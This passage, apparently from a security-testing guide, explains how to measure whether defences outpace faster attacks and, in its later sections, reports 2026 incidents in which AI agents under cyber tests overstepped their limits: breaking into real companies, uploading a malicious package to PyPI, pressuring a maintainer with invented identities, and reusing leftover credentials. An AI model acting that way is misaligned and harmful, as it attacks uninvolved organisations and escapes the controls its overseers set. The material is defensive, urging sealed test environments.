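Dividing the attack's duration by detection and response time would give a ratio that could be compared across studies, provided both times came from the same network and started at the same moment. The ratio would also have to be averaged over many runs, because results vary between runs. The two undefended sessions on the enterprise network ended with 6 and 11 machines lost. In the April study, only the Opus 4.6 defence of the military network has both a detection time and a containment time. Even there, the ratio is 60 if the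 attack is timed to the loss of the whole network and at most about 5 if it is timed to the loss of the first firewall.

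## How to test a control's dependence on human response

A company can avoid most of these problems by timing attack and response together on its own network. It also has to find out what would happen if nobody responded. The procedure below covers both. The first four steps need only records and a spreadsheet, and the other three need a simulated attack.

1. List every human act between the attacker's first detectable action and containment.
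2. Mark each act as racing, blocking or after the fact.
3. Measure how long each act takes, including at night and at weekends, and keep the slowest cases as well as the mean.
4. Calculate the break-even compression of each control.
5. Run a safe simulated attack while the responders watch without acting, and record which controls still hold.
6. Replay the attack at rising speed until the control fails.
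7. Repeat with several incidents at once.

### Listing the acts and marking them

The log of a past incident is a better source for the list than the response plan because it records each time someone had to read something, ask permission or type a command. At the firm in the earlier example, the 120 minutes of detection and response include time spent phoning a manager and finding whoever runs the affected server. They may also include time spent waking the one engineer who knows the firewall's password, a step few plans would include.

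A decision on the list can also be wrong. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the company's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced the activity to agents moving through the network using an improvised message board. The on-call staff then decided to let the test continue. A team that times only its completed responses would leave such a case out of its average, so it should also count how often staff investigate a real problem and take no action.

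The team can classify a human act by asking what happens to the attack if the person never performs it. The act is racing if the attack continues and blocking if the attack has to wait. An act that only repairs damage comes after the fact.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows how controls differ in their dependence on human response. AISI had given AI agents internet access so that they could download tools for attacking a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer's review was a blocking control, since the code could not enter the project without approval, and the maintainer refused. AISI's staff were racing the agents when they shut down the machines. After the fact, they searched all 122 runs of the test and found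 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

### Timing the response, weekends included

AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert on the morning of Tuesday 28 July. The unsanctioned activity had begun on Saturday 25 July, so detection and response together took about three days.

The team should record at least four moments: the attacker's first detectable action, the alert, a person's first look at the alert, and containment. Published detection times may combine some of these. Balassone and colleagues measure detection time up to the defender's first alert, log entry or responsive action, whichever comes first. A log entry that nobody reads would therefore count as detection, even though no response has begun.

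Suppose the illustrative firm's 120 minutes apply only in working hours, and that it takes longer at other times:

| When the attack starts | Hours in the week | Detection and response (min) | Break-even compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 40 | 120 | 4 |
| Weekday nights | 64 | 240 | 2 |
| Friday evening to Monday morning | 64 | 600 | 0.8 |
| Whole week, weighted mean | 168 | 349 | 1.4 |

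A break-even below 1 means that the control is too slow even against a human operator. The mean response time is slightly shorter than the 480-minute attack, but for 38% of the week the firm responds too slowly to stop it. An attacker who can choose when to start will choose the weekend, so the firm should judge the control by its 600-minute weekend response time.

Response times also vary within each row, and a small sample can miss the slowest ones. If the team times 20 responses, there is a 36% chance that the sample includes none of the slowest 5% (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). The team would need to time 59 responses to cut that chance below 5%. Records of real alerts are the most practical source for a sample that large, because 59 exercises in the middle of the night would be hard to stage.

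### Watching without acting

In the watch-only run, responders see the alerts as usual and write down what they would do and when, but they don't intervene. Automatic responses stay on because they work without a person. If the attacker requests an approval, the approver doesn't answer. Whatever the attacker fails to reach is protected by something other than a timely human response.

The run should last as long as the longest period when the firm might have nobody available. For this firm, that is the 64 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning. A two-hour run would not reveal that an approval request left unanswered for a day goes through automatically.

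The defended and undefended trials by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues differed in preparation as well as response. A company should leave its preparations in place and remove only the response.

The exercise also needs someone outside it who can stop it, and marker files in place of real customer data. The response times recorded in the watch-only run are likely to be too short, because writing "disable the account" takes seconds, while disabling it may require calling someone and persuading them. The team should use that run to see which controls hold without human action, and measure response times in runs where people carry out the response.

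### Raising the speed

To test the control at different speeds, the team records the commands and timing of one simulated attack, then replays them with shorter pauses. It can keep doubling the speed until the control fails, then try speeds between the last two. The team should shorten only the pauses that the attacker controls. The wait for an administrator to log in should stay the same, as should the time for a file copy that already uses the network's full bandwidth.

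The control usually fails more and more often over a range of speeds. For example, the firm might contain the attack in ten of ten runs at double speed, eight at triple speed, five at four times normal speed and none at eight times. At the calculated break-even of four times normal speed, the firm would then fail to contain the attack half the time. If it wants to contain the attack in at least nine runs out of ten, double speed is the highest speed it has shown it can handle.

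Past increases in attack speed give some idea of how much margin to look for. Help Net Security's *Measuring security performance in real-time, not once a quarter* gives CrowdStrike's breakout times as 98 minutes in 2021 and 29 minutes in 2025, a compression factor of 3.4 in four years. If whole attacks sped up at that pace, they would use up a margin of 4 in about four and a half years, compared with the three years implied by the 2025 rate alone.

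### Several incidents at once

Anthropic points out that the standard exercise assumes a single critical flaw with a working exploit appearing on a Monday, and recommends an exercise with five incidents in the same week.

The firm's 120 minutes consist of 15 minutes of detection and 105 of human work. If five attacks start together and one team handles them in turn, it contains them like this:

| Attack | Contained after (min) | Break-even compression |
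|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 4 |
| Second | 225 | 2.1 |
| Third | 330 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 435 | 1.1 |
| Fifth | 540 | 0.9 |

The fifth attack succeeds even though it runs at human speed, during working hours, and the team performs exactly as it did against a single attack. If software is authorized in advance to isolate machines, the attacks don't have to wait for people to respond, and the firm can contain all five in 18 minutes.

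Five incidents in a week are an easier test of the first response than five in an hour. If they started at random times, there would be only a 19% chance that any two of the team's 105-minute responses overlapped. But cleaning up after each incident may take days, so the week-long version is a good test of the people who rebuild machines and talk to customers. A company that worries about automated attacks should run both tests.

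### Scoring the firm's controls

The table applies the procedure to five of the firm's controls, with the end of the 480-minute attack as the deadline. It assumes that the intruder starts with one fresh token and that copying the data out requires a manager's approval.

| Control | Human step | Break-even compression | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert and response, working hours | Triage, escalation, decision and containment | 4 | Holds up to 4 times human speed |
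| Alert and response, weekend | The same, with a longer wait | 0.8 | Fails |
| Alert and response, five attacks at once | The same, in a queue | 0.9 for the last attack | Fails |
| 60-minute tokens, no replacement possible | None | 8 | Holds up to 8 times human speed |
| 60-minute tokens, intruder can renew them | None | Below 1 | Fails |
| Blocking approval | A manager approves the transfer | No limit | Holds |
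| Segmentation | None during the attack | No limit | Holds |
| Offline backups | Staff restore the data afterwards | No limit | Holds, for recovery only |

The token rows show why the team should include controls with no human step, since a fast attack can also beat a clock.

A control "holds" if a faster attack gains nothing against it, and each such verdict needs a check. For the approval, the watch-only run has to show that the transfer stops if nobody responds. For segmentation, the simulated attacker should try every credential it has found, because the barrier is irrelevant if one of them gives access to the database through a permitted route. For the backups, someone has to restore a machine and time it. Restoration doesn't have to outpace the attacker, but a firm that needs three weeks for it may still go out of business.

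The verdicts are more useful when grouped by loss. An approval and a network barrier also protect the firm's customer data, so the weekend failure of alert and response may be tolerable there. Of the controls in the table, only alert and response, and perhaps token expiry, could stop an intruder from encrypting the office computers. Backups would limit that damage but not prevent it. The firm should therefore authorise automatic isolation against this loss first, which would raise the break-even to 27.

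For firms handing triage over to a model, Anthropic suggests starting with one rule that produces many false alarms and comparing the model's verdicts with a human reviewer's for two weeks. If they agree often enough, the firm can move on to the next rule. The reviewer may also be wrong, so it helps to mix in alerts from simulated attacks, for which the team knows the right verdict.

### What existing methods supply

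Tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented incident, are good at finding actions that the list has missed. The leader can simulate any attack speed by choosing when to announce that the data is gone. However, the response times are only the staff's own estimates, which will usually be optimistic.

Red teams attack the real network, so real defenders can respond to them. In 1997 the US Defense Department ran Eligible Receiver, a classified exercise in which a team from the National Security Agency used only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment. *AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes similar exercises at AI companies, reports that existing defences proved inadequate even against these simple attacks. A red team can record when defenders notice it and when they shut it out. But the attack moves at the team's own working pace, and few companies can afford to repeat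 the exercise enough times to compare several speeds.

Atomic Red Team is a free library of small, safe tests, each of which imitates one attack technique. It takes an afternoon, according to Anthropic, to run a handful and check which ones the company's logs recorded. This shows whether the company would detect those techniques, but not how long people would take to respond, and it doesn't test a chain of techniques. Caldera, an open-source tool from the non-profit MITRE, runs such chains and lets the operator set the pause between techniques, so a team can use it for the speed runs.

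Commercial products run simulated attacks continuously. Tim Nan, whose company digiDations sells one, describes every cycle as a live drill for the SOC. He told Help Net Security that the question should change from whether a team detected an attack to whether it detected and responded fast enough to prevent real damage. This is the right question, but the product figures in the interview are counts of techniques, detection rules and attacker groups, and none is a response time. A buyer should ask whether the product records containment or only the alert.

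Financial regulators require the most realistic tests. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, important financial firms must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally every three years. Testers imitate known attackers on live systems without most of the defenders knowing. The attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks, which is realistic for a patient intruder, but firms learn little from it about how they would respond to a fast one.

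| Method | Times a real response | Varies attack speed |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | No, staff estimate it | Yes, on paper |
| Red team | Yes | Rarely |
| Atomic Red Team | No | No, it runs single techniques |
| Caldera | If the team records containment | Yes, through the pauses |
| Continuous attack simulation | If the team records containment | Depends on the product |
| Regulators' threat-led tests | Yes | Not by design |
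| AI attacker on a range | Yes, if the range has a defender | Not by design |

A reasonable combination is a tabletop exercise for the list, a few unannounced red-team runs for the response times, and a replayed attack for the watch-only and speed runs.

### What twenty clean runs prove

Suppose the firm contains the simulated attack in all 20 of its trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still gives such a clean record a 5% chance is

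p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a control passes all 20 trials, the firm can say with 95% confidence only that the control's failure rate is below about 14%. At a 14% failure rate, a firm that faced ten such attacks in a year would have a 78% chance of the control failing at least once.

| Trials | Failures seen | True failure rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 45% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
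| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

These figures hold only if the trials are independent. Five runs on the same evening share the same analysts, workload and network state. If the firm does five runs on each of four evenings, and half of the variation in results comes from the evening, its 20 trials provide only as much information as about seven independent ones. The upper limit then rises to roughly 36%. Adding evenings therefore helps more than adding runs to each evening.

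For a blocking control, repeating an attack adds less evidence, and varying the attacks matters more. Twenty failed attempts to use a network path that doesn't exist show the same thing as one, and reading the firewall's configuration may be better evidence.

Some failures are too rare for any such programme to find. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. A failure that occurs once in 23,500 runs would almost certainly not show up in 20, and a tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In AISI's test, by contrast, unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Failure rates depend on the set-up, so a company can't assume that its own will resemble either of these.

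### How a test can mislead

An announced drill misses most of what it should measure, because people are at their desks with the right windows open and the manager answers on the first ring. It gives the best working-hours response time and doesn't reveal that a weekend response takes 600 minutes. The intrusions that Anthropic found were an accidental, unannounced test. Anthropic could initially reach two of the three organisations it first identified, and neither had detected anything. Two organisations are too few to generalise from, but a scheduled exercise would probably not have produced that result.

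When tests are kept secret, responders who know that they happen may mistake a real attack for one. The staff who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June were seeing activity from a test that was supposed to involve hacking. A company can give someone outside the SOC a short list of the addresses and accounts used in an exercise. That person confirms whether an alert came from the exercise only after the team has contained the activity.

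Attack scripts that the defenders have seen before also make their results look better than they should. Security products may recognise the exact commands in a public test library but miss an attacker who uses different commands for the same action. After three replays, the analysts will know which machine the attack will reach next. The team still needs replays to compare speeds fairly, so it should rotate several recorded attacks and add a few runs in which the attacker chooses its own steps.

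Testing each control alone does not reveal shared dependencies, such as a login server whose failure would disable several controls at once. During the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's internal systems. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its monitoring tool. An intruder with those credentials might be able to switch off the detection that several racing controls depend on. At least one run should therefore leave every control in place and let the attacker start with stolen administrator credentials.

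### Keeping the test attacker inside the test

An AI agent is a more realistic attacker than a script because it picks its own next step, but it can also pick targets outside the test, as several agents did in 2026. Apart from the attack on Hugging Face, models from at least three developers reached real websites from environments built by Irregular, the testing company. OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic had told their models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' servers in May during Irregular's tests. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes that incident to a configuration error too. A Meta spokesperson told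 Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much like other companies' models.

One of Irregular's invented companies happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real website and broke in. In a different test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.

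A supervisor with a stop button is an effective control only if they can act before the attack does its damage. AISI's staff needed up to an hour to respond after their alert, about as long as the malicious package was online. The main protection should therefore be a sealed environment with no route to the internet, which works without a human response. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testers to verify the seal before every evaluation. It also tells them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic's own tests now include software that checks for escape attempts, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

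Ordinary monitoring works poorly during attack tests because nearly everything in the logs looks like an attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run, so watching only the first hour would have missed them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that the company's new live blocking monitors would have reliably caught its cases. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated.

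This procedure creates a danger because, if the control holds, the agent has no permitted way to finish its task. Several of the incidents began in much the same way. Some of AISI's agents wrongly believed, because of a faulty prompt, that no solution existed within the rules. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic later built a simulated challenge whose only solution was out of bounds, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A company should therefore give its test agent a working way to stop and tell it that "I can get no further" is a complete answer.

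Instructions should also name the permitted targets and give orders, such as "do not access the internet", instead of describing the environment. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the signs that the network was real became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clear wording reduces the risk, but the test environment still needs to be sealed.

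Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how to interpret the incidents. Irregular thinks the shared-name incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, since the real site was easy to break into. Anthropic at first called its cases closer to operational failures, but in September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in their own favour. A company running a test does not need to resolve this disagreement, because sealing the environment would have prevented these incidents whichever view is right.

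New websites appear all the time, so Irregular plans to recheck its invented domain names before each run. A company can avoid the problem by using names ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing. It should also rebuild the environment after every run, because anything left behind is dangerous and means that the runs are no longer independent trials. One of OpenAI's models used signing keys that earlier agents had left behind to create a new administrator credential, and in AISI's test GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Siddik recommends listing every tool, credential and path out of the environment beforehand, and deciding who may pause the run and who notifies outsiders if something goes wrong.

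The speed runs don't need a live agent, because the team can let an agent attack a sealed copy of the network once, check the recorded commands and replay those. A replay can still do damage if a command contains the wrong address, but it can't add new targets.
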